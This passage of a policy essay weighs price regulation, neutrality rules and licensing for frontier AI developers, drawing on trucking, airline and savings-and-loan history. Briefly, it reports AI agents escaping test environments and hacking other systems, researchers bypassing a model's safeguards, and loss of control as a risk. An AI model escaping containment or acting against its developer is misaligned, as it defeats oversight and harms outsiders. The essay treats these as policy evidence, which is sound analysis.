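Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and put half the shares of leading AI companies in a public fund, according to *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026). Such a fund would profit from high prices, so its managers would have to give up income to lower them. Sharma objects in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (2026) that public stakes would weaken the pressure that losses put on companies. Sharma would instead use antitrust law to unwind cloud companies' stakes in AI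 developers, such as Microsoft's 27 percent of OpenAI.

### An AI rate case

A rate case is the hearing at which a regulator decides what a utility may charge. The usual calculation is

price = (O + D + s × K) / Q

where O is the year's running costs, D is depreciation, s is the allowed return, K is the capital not yet paid off and Q is the number of units sold.

Rapid depreciation is the main difficulty with models. Suppose a company spends $12 billion developing a model that customers will use for one year, and $8 billion running it. The capital falls steadily from $12 billion to zero over the year, so it averages $6 billion, and a 10 percent return on it is $0.6 billion. Customers pay $20.6 billion in total. Electricity hearings spend much of their time on the allowed return, but here it is only 3 percent of the bill. Most of the rest is the $12 billion development cost, and the regulator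 has few similar projects to help it judge whether the company needed to spend that much.

Spreading the cost over five years would lower the first year's bill, but the company would still have $9.6 billion to recover when the model went out of date. California's utilities faced the same problem with their nuclear plants. A regulator could add the unrecovered cost to the price of the next model, but many customers would leave for a competitor, which most California households could not do.

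A regulator that bases prices on costs would also have to decide whether to count failed research. If it counts only the training runs that worked, companies will avoid risky ideas, just as telephone companies had reason not to build networks that rivals could lease at cost. If it counts every run, customers will pay for careless spending too. It could try to exclude only the careless experiments, but an outsider would find it hard to tell them from unlucky ones.

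Data centres fit the method better because they last for years. But the same chips train new models, run internal research and serve customers. A company whose prices are regulated only for some customers would want to assign as much of the shared cost as possible to those customers.

#### The unit and its quality

AI companies already charge by the token, so a regulator would probably start by capping the price per token. Suppose the cap is $10 per million tokens. A model that completes a programming job in 200,000 tokens costs the customer $2. Its successor reasons longer and uses 400,000, so the job costs $4 even though the company has obeyed the cap. The regulator would have to decide whether the new answer is worth the extra $2. Charging by the hour of computing would reward slow models, and charging by the finished job would require someone to decide when a job is finished.

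Companies can also change a model's quality without changing its name or price. If the price cap is $10, the full model costs $7 to run and a smaller version costs $4, switching customers to the smaller one doubles the profit. Customers may not notice at first, because answers vary anyway. A regulator could check quality with test questions, but it would need to keep them secret and replace them often, or companies could train their models to do well on them.

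Delay would be a problem even if the regulator measured everything correctly. At the average pace the OECD measured from 2024 to 2026, quality-adjusted prices fall by about 40 percent every nine months. A cap based on prices nine months old would be about 70 percent above the current price, so it would only correct an overcharge larger than that. If the law fixed the price instead of capping it, customers would have to pay the outdated price.

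#### Which old failures would return

The results of price control in AI would depend heavily on the details of the rule.

| Past failure | Where it would recur | Where it would not |
|---|---|---|
| Truckers agreed on rates and protested cheaper ones | Companies must file prices, and competitors can object | A maximum price only, with no filing or entry permit |
| Railroads charged some customers more to keep rates low for others | Business customers pay for cheap service to other groups, and can leave for open-weight models | Taxpayers fund the cheap service |
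| Railroads could not close lines that lost money | Companies must keep old models running on scarce chips | Companies may withdraw a model after reasonable notice |
| Telephone companies waited years to offer new services | Each new model needs an approved price before sale | Companies can set the price at launch, subject to later review |
| Gas ran short under price ceilings | Chips are scarce and the cap is below the cost of adding capacity | Costs fall faster than the cap |
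| Utilities had a reason to overbuild | Data centres earn a generous allowed return | Models, which lose value too fast to earn much return |
| Cable companies offered fewer channels at the controlled price | Companies can quietly reduce a model's quality | Customers can check quality and switch, although a cap would then add little |

The kind of shortage seen in gas is the most immediate problem, because AI companies have often been short of computing power. Under a binding price cap, they would have to ration it, for example by limiting each customer's use or favouring customers they liked.

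### Whether to leave prices alone

Goldstein and Salib would do "nothing, at least for now" about prices even if frontier AI were a natural monopoly. They compare a leading developer's temporary profits to those from a patent, which allows high prices for a time to give inventors a reason to invest. They cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that innovation is greatest when companies face some competition but not so much that they can't profit from a new idea. In AI, cheaper models soon catch up, so high prices don't last long.

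They also see a contradiction among the utility tools, because classic price regulation accepts one dominant seller and controls it, while public competitors and interoperability are meant to create more sellers.

Sitaraman replies that utility law often helped industries grow. It gave railroads and power companies a stable basis for building and encouraged other businesses to invest because they could count on service at a fair price. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) add in *AI Neutrality* that frequent changes in the market leader may not protect customers. They describe a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has market power for a few months and turns it into a lasting advantage.

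Neither reply makes a strong case for setting prices today. Prices have fallen steeply without a regulator, and no method like those used to regulate electricity prices could keep up with them. A serial monopoly poses a clearer risk to access than to prices, since even a short interruption can ruin a business that relies on one model. Goldstein and Salib object much less to measures that increase competition, so the two sides are closer on equal treatment than on price control.

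### Equal treatment of customers

Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a neutrality law for AI models, partly copied from the Communications Act of 1934. It would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability or access. A company could still charge more for faster service if it offered that service to everyone on the same terms. It could not charge customers for switching, give its affiliates priority when computing power is short, or use an application's private business data to compete with that application.

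Their main example is Windsurf, a company that sold an AI coding tool. In May 2025 news reports said OpenAI had agreed to buy it. Within a month Anthropic gave Windsurf less than five days' notice that it was ending direct access to Claude models. Anthropic said it was saving capacity for lasting partnerships, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold a competing tool, Claude Code. Some frustrated users left Windsurf. The sale to OpenAI never closed, and Windsurf later listed more than 20 models, including Anthropic's.

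In January 2026, press reports said Anthropic had restricted the use of Claude by xAI, a rival developer whose staff used Claude through the coding tool Cursor, an Anthropic customer. Ramzanali and Rajan also cite a Federal Trade Commission finding that a cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for leading chips to serve its partner, a large AI developer.

These cases show that AI companies can exclude customers and sometimes do, but not that exclusion is common or has raised prices. Such disputes would also be hard for a court to judge. Ramzanali and Rajan say their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, but Anthropic could have replied that Windsurf differed from its other customers because it was about to join OpenAI, which might use Claude's answers to improve its own models.

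An equal-treatment rule is also easy to evade if prices aren't controlled. Suppose it costs a developer $3 to run its model for one coding job. It charges every coding tool $10 per job, including its own, and each tool has $2 of other costs. If the developer's tool charges customers $11, a competing tool that matches that price loses $1 per job. The developer's tool also shows a $1 loss, but the company as a whole earns $6. Preventing this requires either separation or some review of prices, and price review brings back part of the rate case.

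The draft would also make companies publish all their prices and discounts. This would help small customers see whether they are getting a fair deal, but it would also help sellers monitor one another's prices. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88 percent of business spending on model access in 2025. In trucking, unpublished discounts were one way carriers escaped agreed rates.

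Proposals differ on who would enforce these rules. Ramzanali and Rajan mention the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, while *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for Congress to create a new expert agency instead of stretching laws written for other industries. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act already bans similar conduct by large platforms, but the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI, according to *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026).

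### Refusing dangerous customers

A railroad with a duty to serve could carry almost anyone's grain without much risk to the public, but an AI company may have good reason to refuse a customer who seems to be planning fraud or a cyberattack. Narechania and Sitaraman propose equal access, but they also suggest making cloud and model companies liable for what users do, so that the companies screen users, or requiring users to hold a licence. They acknowledge that screening could make it harder for newcomers to enter the market.

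Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new customer will cause serious harm, which would cost the AI company $20 million in lawsuits and lost business. The expected loss is $20,000. If the customer would bring in $5,000 of profit, the company refuses. If a neutrality law adds an expected penalty of $30,000 for refusing, refusal costs the company $35,000, including the lost profit, so it serves the customer. If the harm to outsiders would be $500 million, the public then bears an expected loss of $500,000.

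The draft law tries to avoid this with exceptions for companies controlled by foreign adversaries, entities on sanctions and security lists, and malicious or illegal activity. The adversary exception would cover a policy Anthropic announced in September 2025, under which it would stop serving companies more than half owned by firms from regions where it does not sell, such as China, wherever those companies operate.

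The misuse exception is badly worded. It states that nothing in the law requires a company to protect against malicious activity, whereas Ramzanali and Rajan seem to have meant that a company may refuse customers in order to protect against it. The exception also leaves out conduct that is legal but risky, such as detailed questions about dangerous viruses from someone with no evident reason to ask.

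A broad safety exception has the opposite weakness, because a company could justify refusing a competitor by claiming it was dangerous. Regulators could reduce both problems by protecting any refusal that follows a published safety policy, as long as the company applies the policy equally to its own affiliates. They could then look closely at refusals of direct competitors. This approach would not have protected Anthropic's Windsurf decision, which the company explained by capacity and OpenAI's involvement, not by danger.

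### Requiring companies to open their models

Another way to widen access is to require developers to publish more about their models, or even the parameters. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that this would be enough, since most businesses would still run open models on a few cloud companies' machines. Xu and colleagues point out that a developer can respond to such a rule by raising its price.

The economic model has two periods. In the first, one developer sells its AI model to one application company, and chooses a fee and a degree of openness. Greater openness makes the AI model cheaper to adapt, so the application company invests more in it. In the second, a new developer arrives. The application company's experience with the first AI model gives it a reason to stay, but some of the information the first developer published makes the newcomer's model easier to adopt.

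If this learning is strong, the first developer opens its model only partly and charges a low initial fee, earning less at first to keep the application company as a customer later. If a rule required full openness, the application company would leave anyway, so the developer would have no reason to keep the initial fee low. It would raise that fee, and the application company might invest less in the first period even though the model would be easier to adapt.

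Whether people are worse off depends on which of the two effects is larger. If the higher fee costs the economy $3 billion in the first period and easier adoption of the newcomer's model is worth $2 billion in the second, the mandate causes a net loss of $1 billion. If the second-period gain is instead $4 billion, the mandate produces a net gain of $1 billion. Xu and colleagues call the case with a net loss an "openness trap". In other cases, full openness does no harm in their model and may help.

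The result depends on the strong assumptions that the quality of the underlying models stays fixed and that the application company's experience is useful only with the first developer's model. The welfare measure includes only the developers, the application company and its users, so it leaves out harm from others misusing published parameters. The mandate is also more extreme than the European Union's AI Act and a 2025 California law, which require certain documents and disclosures but not full openness.

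When Xu and colleagues let the application company reuse its experience with a different model, the trap could disappear. A common interface of the kind Narechania and Sitaraman propose might have the same effect. But customers would not necessarily keep the low fee, because the developer has less reason to offer it if they can leave easily, with or without a mandate.

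## Competition and safety, from trucks and banks to AI developers

The evidence that deregulation worked is mostly about what customers paid, and little of it covers effects on people outside the sale. In 2018, large truck crashes in the United States killed about 800 truck drivers and 4,800 other people, most of them road users, according to Ryley and Belzer (2024), in *Truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance*. Few of those 4,800 were involved in the freight contract.

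### Why economists expected more accidents

Savage (2003), in *Deregulation and Safety*, explains why many people thought deregulation would make transport more dangerous. Customers can see a carrier's price but not how well it maintains its brakes. A new company could therefore charge as much as a careful one, skimp on safety and leave the industry before customers found out. An honest newcomer could misjudge the risk, because training and equipment cost money now, while the accidents they prevent might be years away. An established company close to bankruptcy could cut maintenance, since bankruptcy would protect it from claims after a crash.

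The old entry permits had kept many such companies out. Unions also tended to make work safer, because they represented older workers, who were less willing to take risks.

### Accident rates after deregulation

Crash rates in trucking, rail and aviation had nevertheless fallen by half when Savage wrote in 2003. The number of fatal truck crashes stayed about the same while truck mileage doubled. Seat belts, better emergency care and less drunk driving made roads safer for everyone, but the fatal crash rate fell faster for large trucks than for vehicles overall. The large airlines' fatal accident rate stayed close to its 1960–1978 trend, except for a few worse years around 1989 and 1990.

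On the railroads, safety had worsened under economic regulation. Companies short of money neglected their track in the 1960s, and derailments increased. Congress responded in 1970 by giving the Federal Railroad Administration power to set and enforce safety standards. The rate of collisions and derailments peaked in 1978 and later fell to a quarter of that level. The railroads credited their better finances, while the safety regulators said the companies now had the money to do what inspectors asked. Track spending and government inspections both rose until the mid-1990s, so their effects cannot be separated in the figures. Trains also did less switching in yards, where most collisions and derailments happen.

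Truck safety rules became stricter too. Laws passed in 1982, 1984 and 1986 tightened vehicle standards, introduced uniform tests for commercial drivers and paid for roadside inspections. Savage argues that entry controls had served as an unstated safety rule in trucking, which governments had to replace with explicit rules.

Studies of truck accidents reach different conclusions about the 1980 Act's own effect on safety. Traynor and McCarthy (1991), in *Trucking Deregulation and Highway Safety*, found that the Act did not make highways more dangerous and may have made them safer. They accounted for changes in route restrictions and mileage, which earlier work had ignored. Dammen (2005), in *The Effects of Safety Practices, Technology Adoption, and Firm Characteristics*, cites a study that found safety kept improving after 1980, but more slowly than before. Dammen cautiously concludes that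 deregulation had little or no effect overall, and attributes the mixed results to poor accident data and the gradual pace of reform.

The evidence on new companies is clearer. Between 1980 and 1984, new carriers had accident rates 27 to 33 percent higher than established ones, and the newest carriers' rates were nearly 70 percent higher. A difference of that size can be hard to see in industry totals. If newcomers drive a tenth of all miles and have 30 percent more accidents per mile, the industry's rate rises by only 3 percent, which better roads and brakes can soon offset. Smaller carriers also tend to have higher crash rates, according to a study of 75,000 trucking firms described by Northwestern University.

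Deregulation also affected safety by changing how people and goods travelled. Savage cites an estimate that moving freight from trains to trucks caused 30 to 230 extra deaths a year. Cheaper flights, by contrast, drew people off the roads and prevented an estimated 200 to 300 road deaths a year between 1978 and 1988. An airline regulator that looked only at plane crashes would have missed most of airline deregulation's effect on safety.

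Winston wrote that consumers' gains from deregulating airlines, railroads and trucking came "without compromising safety". The footnote to that passage covers wages and jobs, not accidents. Overall accident rates support the statement, but they reflect deregulation combined with much stricter safety enforcement, so they do not show what would have happened if Congress had freed prices and entry without changing enforcement.

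### Drivers' pay

Competition lowered pay for many truck drivers, and several studies link pay to crashes. Belzer, Rodriguez and Sedo (2002) used three datasets in *Paying for Safety*.

| Data | Difference associated with 10 percent higher pay |
|---|---|
| 11,540 drivers at the carrier J.B. Hunt, before and after a large pay increase | 34 percent lower crash risk for a higher starting rate; 6 percent lower for a raise |
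| More than 100 carriers that haul full loads | 9.2 percent fewer crashes |
| Drivers surveyed at truck stops in five Midwestern states | A 10.9 percent chance of a crash in the past year instead of 13.8 percent |

The Hunt study has the best design because it followed drivers at one company, month by month, through a change in pay. But Hunt raised pay to reduce crashes and turnover, and made other changes at the same time, such as promising to get drivers home within two weeks of a request. The workforce also changed, and drivers' average age rose from 38.0 to 41.6. In the truck-stop survey, the model as a whole was not statistically significant, although the results for pay were.

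Much of the effect probably comes from hiring. A carrier that pays more can attract safer drivers from its competitors, but the industry as a whole can do this only by drawing better workers from other jobs. The figures therefore probably overstate what an industry-wide raise would achieve. Pay may also change how people drive. After a large carrier raised pay by an average of 39.1 percent, crashes also fell among drivers who already worked there, controlling for experience (Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer, 2006).

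Fatigue may be one reason higher pay is linked to safer trucking. Belzer and colleagues estimated that drivers paid 31.4 cents a mile chose to work about 65 hours a week, while those paid 42.1 cents chose about 51. Bowling Green State University's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads* (2026) reports that, in a study of more than 40,000 carriers, the link between pay and safety weakened when drivers had few other job options or carriers' costs rose.

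### Airline profits

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether less profitable airlines have more accidents. The study compared the accidents of 35 large American airlines in each year from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins (operating profit as a share of revenue) in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident would not distort the result. Rose controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan flying, and changes over time that affected every airline.

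A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents, or about 3.2 per million departures instead of 3.4. The link held when Rose compared each airline with its own average, so it does not merely reflect some airlines being better managed than others. It was strongest for the smaller airlines. The largest showed no clear effect, perhaps because they depended less on each year's profit to pay for maintenance, or because the Federal Aviation Administration watched them more closely.

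Rose did not treat this as an argument against deregulation. Such an argument would depend on what deregulation did to profits, and Winston reports that airline profits became more volatile but were higher on average than they would have been under regulation. The advice was to send more inspectors to small airlines in financial trouble.

A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, however, found that they were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to Brigham Young University. Each 10 percent deviation from an airline's profit goal went with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. One possible reason is that managers close to a target are tempted to cut safety spending to reach it. A regulator that inspected only the weakest airlines would miss those close to their targets.

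### The savings and loan crisis

Banking shows what can go wrong when governments loosen economic controls and weaken safety supervision at the same time. Savings and loan associations lent most of their deposits as long-term, fixed-rate home mortgages. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. By the end of 1982, 415 of them, with $220 billion in assets, were insolvent. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the fund insuring their deposits had only $6.3 billion, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

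The government kept the associations open and loosened the rules. Regulators cut the capital that owners had to hold from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent. A new association could have $1.3 billion of assets by the end of its first year with only $2 million of capital. Congress phased out limits on deposit interest, let associations lend developers the full appraised value of a project, and raised deposit insurance from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. Some states loosened their rules further, and associations there invested in casinos, ski resorts and windmill farms, though lending to property developers did more damage.

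Supervision was already weak. Federal examiners of savings and loans earned an average of $24,775 in 1984, compared with $37,900 for examiners at the Federal Reserve. California cut its supervisory staff from 178 in 1978 to 44 in 1983. Until 1987, examiners could not make an association set aside money promptly for doubtful loans.

Deposit insurance made this combination dangerous. Suppose an association has $100 million of insured deposits and no capital left. It can put the money into a building project that is equally likely to be worth $130 million or $60 million. The project is worth $95 million on average, which is less than it costs. But the owners gain $30 million if it succeeds and lose nothing if it fails, because the insurer covers the missing $40 million. On average, the owners gain $15 million and the insurer loses $20 million. Depositors have no reason to object, since they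 get their money back either way.

Associations that wanted to grow quickly offered depositors above-market interest, which raised costs for commercial banks and conservatively run associations too. The associations' total assets grew by 56 percent in three years. The cleanup eventually cost about $160 billion.

Winston attributes only a fraction of the disaster to deregulation. The old limits on interest and lending might have destroyed the industry when market rates rose, and lax supervision, deposit insurance and overoptimism about property prices all contributed. This account of the causes is fair, but the freedom to take risks was still harmful because Congress gave it to owners who had little of their own money at stake, while others covered the losses.

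### Charter value

Economists call the future profit that a company loses if it fails its charter value, or franchise value. A bank that expects to earn π a year, with investors who require a return r, has a charter value of

V = π / r

Suppose a gamble would bring a bank's owners an extra gain g but add a probability q of failure, in which case they would lose the bank's charter value V. They will take the gamble if g is greater than q × V. A bank that earns $5 million a year, with a required return of 10 percent, has a charter value of $50 million. It should refuse a gamble that brings $4 million and adds a 10 percent chance of failure, because the expected loss is $5 million. If competition halves the bank's profit, the expected loss falls to $2.5 million and the same gamble looks attractive.

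Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and proposed this as the reason that American banks ran into trouble in the 1980s and not sooner. Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, reports that Keeley found more risk-taking where charter value was lower, but that later studies found mixed results. Bank risk and charter value are hard to measure separately, because the market price of a bank includes the value of its deposit insurance.

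Gan's own test used the Texas property crash of the mid-1980s, which followed a fall in oil prices and a change in federal tax law. Savings and loans in less competitive local markets had higher charter value, and after the crash, those with low charter value were more likely to take greater risks. Between 1984 and 1987, direct investment in property rose from 0.96 to 2.28 percent of assets in Texas and from 0.24 to 0.33 percent elsewhere. Because the crash came from outside the industry, this is better evidence than a comparison of strong and weak banks. But the effect appeared only in cities, and an international study that Gan cites found no strong link between concentrated banking systems and banking crises.

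### Harm to outsiders from frontier AI

Frontier AI can also harm people who never bought it. The table lists the main risks and the operational choices that affect them.

| Harm | Example | Choices that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | A criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers | Customer checks; hacking skills taught in training; security against theft of the model |
| Biological misuse | A model helps someone produce a dangerous virus | Training data; tests before release; whether to publish the parameters |
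| Loss of control | A system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it | Training methods; internal use; monitoring |
| Accidents by agents | An agent damages another company's data while carrying out a task | Permissions; time spent on testing; speed of withdrawal |

Some of these harms also hurt the customer. If an AI agent deletes a business's files, the business will complain or leave, much as passengers avoid an airline after a crash. The victims of biological misuse are more like the family in the oncoming car, because they may have no dealings with the developer. Loss of control could begin inside the company before it has sold anything.

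### Two companies in a race

Suppose companies A and B are each about to finish a model. Each can test it for three months or for one. If they release at the same time, each earns $500 million. If one releases two months earlier, it earns $700 million and the other earns $200 million. Cutting the tests to one month adds a 2 percent chance of a serious accident, which would cost the company $1 billion and outsiders $20 billion. The shorter tests therefore add $20 million to the company's own expected losses. The table gives expected profits in millions of dollars.

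| | B tests for three months | B tests for one month |
|---|---|---|
| A tests for three months | A 500, B 500 | A 200, B 680 |
| A tests for one month | A 680, B 200 | A 480, B 480 |

Each company earns more by cutting its tests, whatever the other does. So both cut their tests, and each earns $480 million instead of $500 million. Outsiders bear an expected loss of $400 million from each company, or $800 million in all. This can happen even if neither company is greedy or careless, because each may prefer that both test for longer but cannot count on the other to do it.

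The result depends on how much a company gains by being first. If that gain were only $10 million, both companies would test for three months. The pressure to shorten testing is therefore strongest when customers quickly move to the best model and stay with it.

### Evidence of competitive pressure

AI companies have accounted for this problem in their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar provision.

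Anthropic went further in February 2026, in version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if its safeguards were not ready for a more dangerous model. Version 3 separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and argued that a pause by one careful developer could leave less careful ones to set the pace. It also introduced regular public risk reports, one of which the evaluation group METR later reviewed.

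These documents are good evidence that companies consider their rivals' behaviour, but they do not show that anyone used the OpenAI clause or that the changes made models more dangerous. A company may also mention competition to justify a change it wanted for other reasons.

Evidence on testing time is more direct. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate some new models, compared with months for earlier ones, and linked this to pressure to release quickly. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Shorter tests are not necessarily worse, so a fair comparison would have to count the dangerous behaviour testers missed under each schedule.

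Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and the European Commission plans formal investigations of the two companies, according to Reuters (December 2026). Testing can therefore harm people who are not customers, even before release. A monopolist's agents could escape too, so these cases do not show that competition was the cause.

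### When safety pays

Companies also have reasons to be careful. ValuJet, a fast-growing airline, had to stop flying in 1996 after a crash near Miami revealed serious maintenance problems. In trucking, *Returns to compensation in trucking* (Faulkiner and Belzer, 2019) found that higher pay helped a large carrier keep experienced drivers, who had lower crash costs and were more productive.

Businesses buy much of what AI companies sell, and they want to avoid leaked data, unreliable agents and lawsuits. A supplier with a poor safety record may lose their contracts. In the example above, suppose that customers could see how long each company had tested, and that any company that cut its tests short lost $250 million of business. If B tested for three months, A would earn $430 million by cutting its tests and $500 million by keeping them, so both companies could keep testing.

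But if B cut its tests, A would earn $230 million by cutting its own and $200 million by keeping them. Customers' preferences would support careful testing only as long as each company expected the other to be careful. Customers would also have to be able to tell which company was careful, and most cannot judge a developer's tests for biological misuse any better than a shipper can judge a truck's brakes. They have less reason to try, since the harm would probably fall on someone else.

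### Standards, liability and insurance

A safety standard that required both companies to test for three months would restore each company's $500 million and remove the extra risk to outsiders, because neither company would lose customers by obeying. The standard would need inspectors, as trucking did after 1980, and someone to decide what counts as a proper test. Savage distinguishes standards that specify equipment and staff from those that set a result, such as a maximum crash rate. Catastrophic AI accidents are too rare for a regulator to wait until it can measure their rate, so it would have to rely on required tests and on near misses, such as an agent's escape.

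Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes but lets the company decide how to prevent that harm. If each company in the example had to cover the full $21 billion, cutting the tests would cost it an expected $420 million, so both would test for three months. But a company that could pay only $5 billion before going bankrupt would face an expected cost of only $100 million, and would cut its tests again.

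Trucking has this problem on a smaller scale. Ryley and Belzer put the average cost of a fatal truck crash at more than $5.6 million in 2023 dollars, while federal law requires most interstate carriers of ordinary freight to have only $750,000 of liability insurance. Liability also fails if nobody can trace the harm to a particular model, as could easily happen after biological misuse.

Compulsory insurance can solve the problem of companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause, if the premium depends on the risk. An insurer that charged $420 million more for the shorter tests would give even a poor company a reason to test for longer. Deposit insurance encouraged savings associations to take risks, because its price did not rise with them. AI insurers would have few past accidents to base a premium on, and might exclude the largest accidents from coverage. Regulators could also require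 a developer to keep some of its own money at risk, as capital rules do for banks.

Liability and insurance work best for accidents caused by AI agents, which are often traceable and may become frequent enough for insurers to price. Standards are better suited to biological misuse and loss of control, because compensation afterwards may be impossible or far too small.

### Would fewer companies be safer?

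The studies of banks and airlines could be used to defend limits on entry. If thin profits lead companies to take risks, a government could restrict the number of AI developers, for example through licences, so that each has more to lose from an accident.

The argument has some support, but it depends on charter value working in AI as it does in banking. A developer with large expected profits has a reason to avoid a ruinous accident, but it can also lose those profits by falling behind. In the two-company race, when customers are worth more, a company loses more by being late as well as by failing. A developer that expects to lose the race may behave like a Texas savings and loan after the crash, because it has little future profit left to protect.

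Higher profit also gives a company no reason to avoid harm that nobody can trace to it, and the company may not spend the money on safety. Limits on entry in trucking probably did improve safety, because the drivers' union took most of the extra income as pay. Railroads faced little threat from new railroads, but they still let their track decay when money ran short. Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents at the largest airlines, and frontier AI companies are also large.

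A better argument for limiting entry is that fewer developers would be easier to inspect. Savage reports that the constant turnover of companies after deregulation strained government inspectors and led to bigger inspection budgets. But bigger budgets cost much less than restricted competition might. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $131 billion in the autumn of 2026. If a limit on entry raised their prices by a fifth, roughly as much as strict entry control raised part-load trucking rates, the same customers would pay about $26 billion more a year. The race between developers would also continue as long as two companies remained.

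Newcomers can be more dangerous than established companies, as the early truck accident figures show. Congress addressed that risk with safety laws that applied to both old and new carriers. Similar laws for AI would keep out developers that could not afford proper tests or insurance but, unlike the old ICC certificates, would let in any that could.

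## Licences and release approvals for AI models

A safety law that lets any careful developer enter the market can still let officials decide when each model goes on sale. Congress has not passed such a law for AI, but in June 2026 the US government forced one company to withdraw two models and persuaded another to hold back its newest model.

### The executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs agencies to develop a classified test of hacking ability, which will be used to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model", but does not define that term. The director of the National Security Agency has the final say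 on which models qualify, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR.

The rest of the process is voluntary. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a developer may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model next, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public could wait longer. A draft that the president declined to sign in May would have allowed 90 days.

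The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that the administration had little desire to regulate the industry.

The agencies finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks and excludes open-weight models, but found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". A day later, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials were considering adding open models. An advocacy group sued for the text on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint*, 2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release the framework.

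### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it cut off everyone.

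Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The concern arose from a report by Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every other model the company tested could write the same code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5.

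Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more legitimate programming work. The government let some US organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after it was withdrawn. Nearly all of this account comes from Anthropic, and the government has not published its evidence. If Anthropic is right about the other models, the withdrawal prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used one of them.

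The legal basis was also weak. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls in this way. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called the law a strained fit, partly because in May 2025 the administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have put model parameters on the list of controlled items.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

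Two White House offices then asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI previewed the model on 26 June to about 20 organisations that the government had approved, according to the newsletter article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. In practice, OpenAI sent officials a list of names and they commented on it, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

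OpenAI said it agreed because this was the best route to a wider release, but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that the practice should not become "the long-term default". *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared the model in early July and that OpenAI scheduled the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

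### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner (2026) argues in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare, that the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system. Conner, who works at a liberal think tank, also makes this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step created a licence. But ten days after the president disclaimed licensing, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's best models off the market, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a limited release. A request from an agency that has just taken a competitor's models off the market is hard to refuse.

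OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since it wanted good relations with the government and the delay was short. One case is not enough to show how voluntary the system is. A developer's refusal would be better evidence, particularly if the government then let the model go on sale.

Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to block a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to secret and unlimited discretion. In Conner's hypothetical example, officials could give one political party's national committee early access to a new model and deny it to the other. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the actual arrangement "the worst version" of licensing, because the government acted after release and without any agreed threshold for danger.

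### State and European laws

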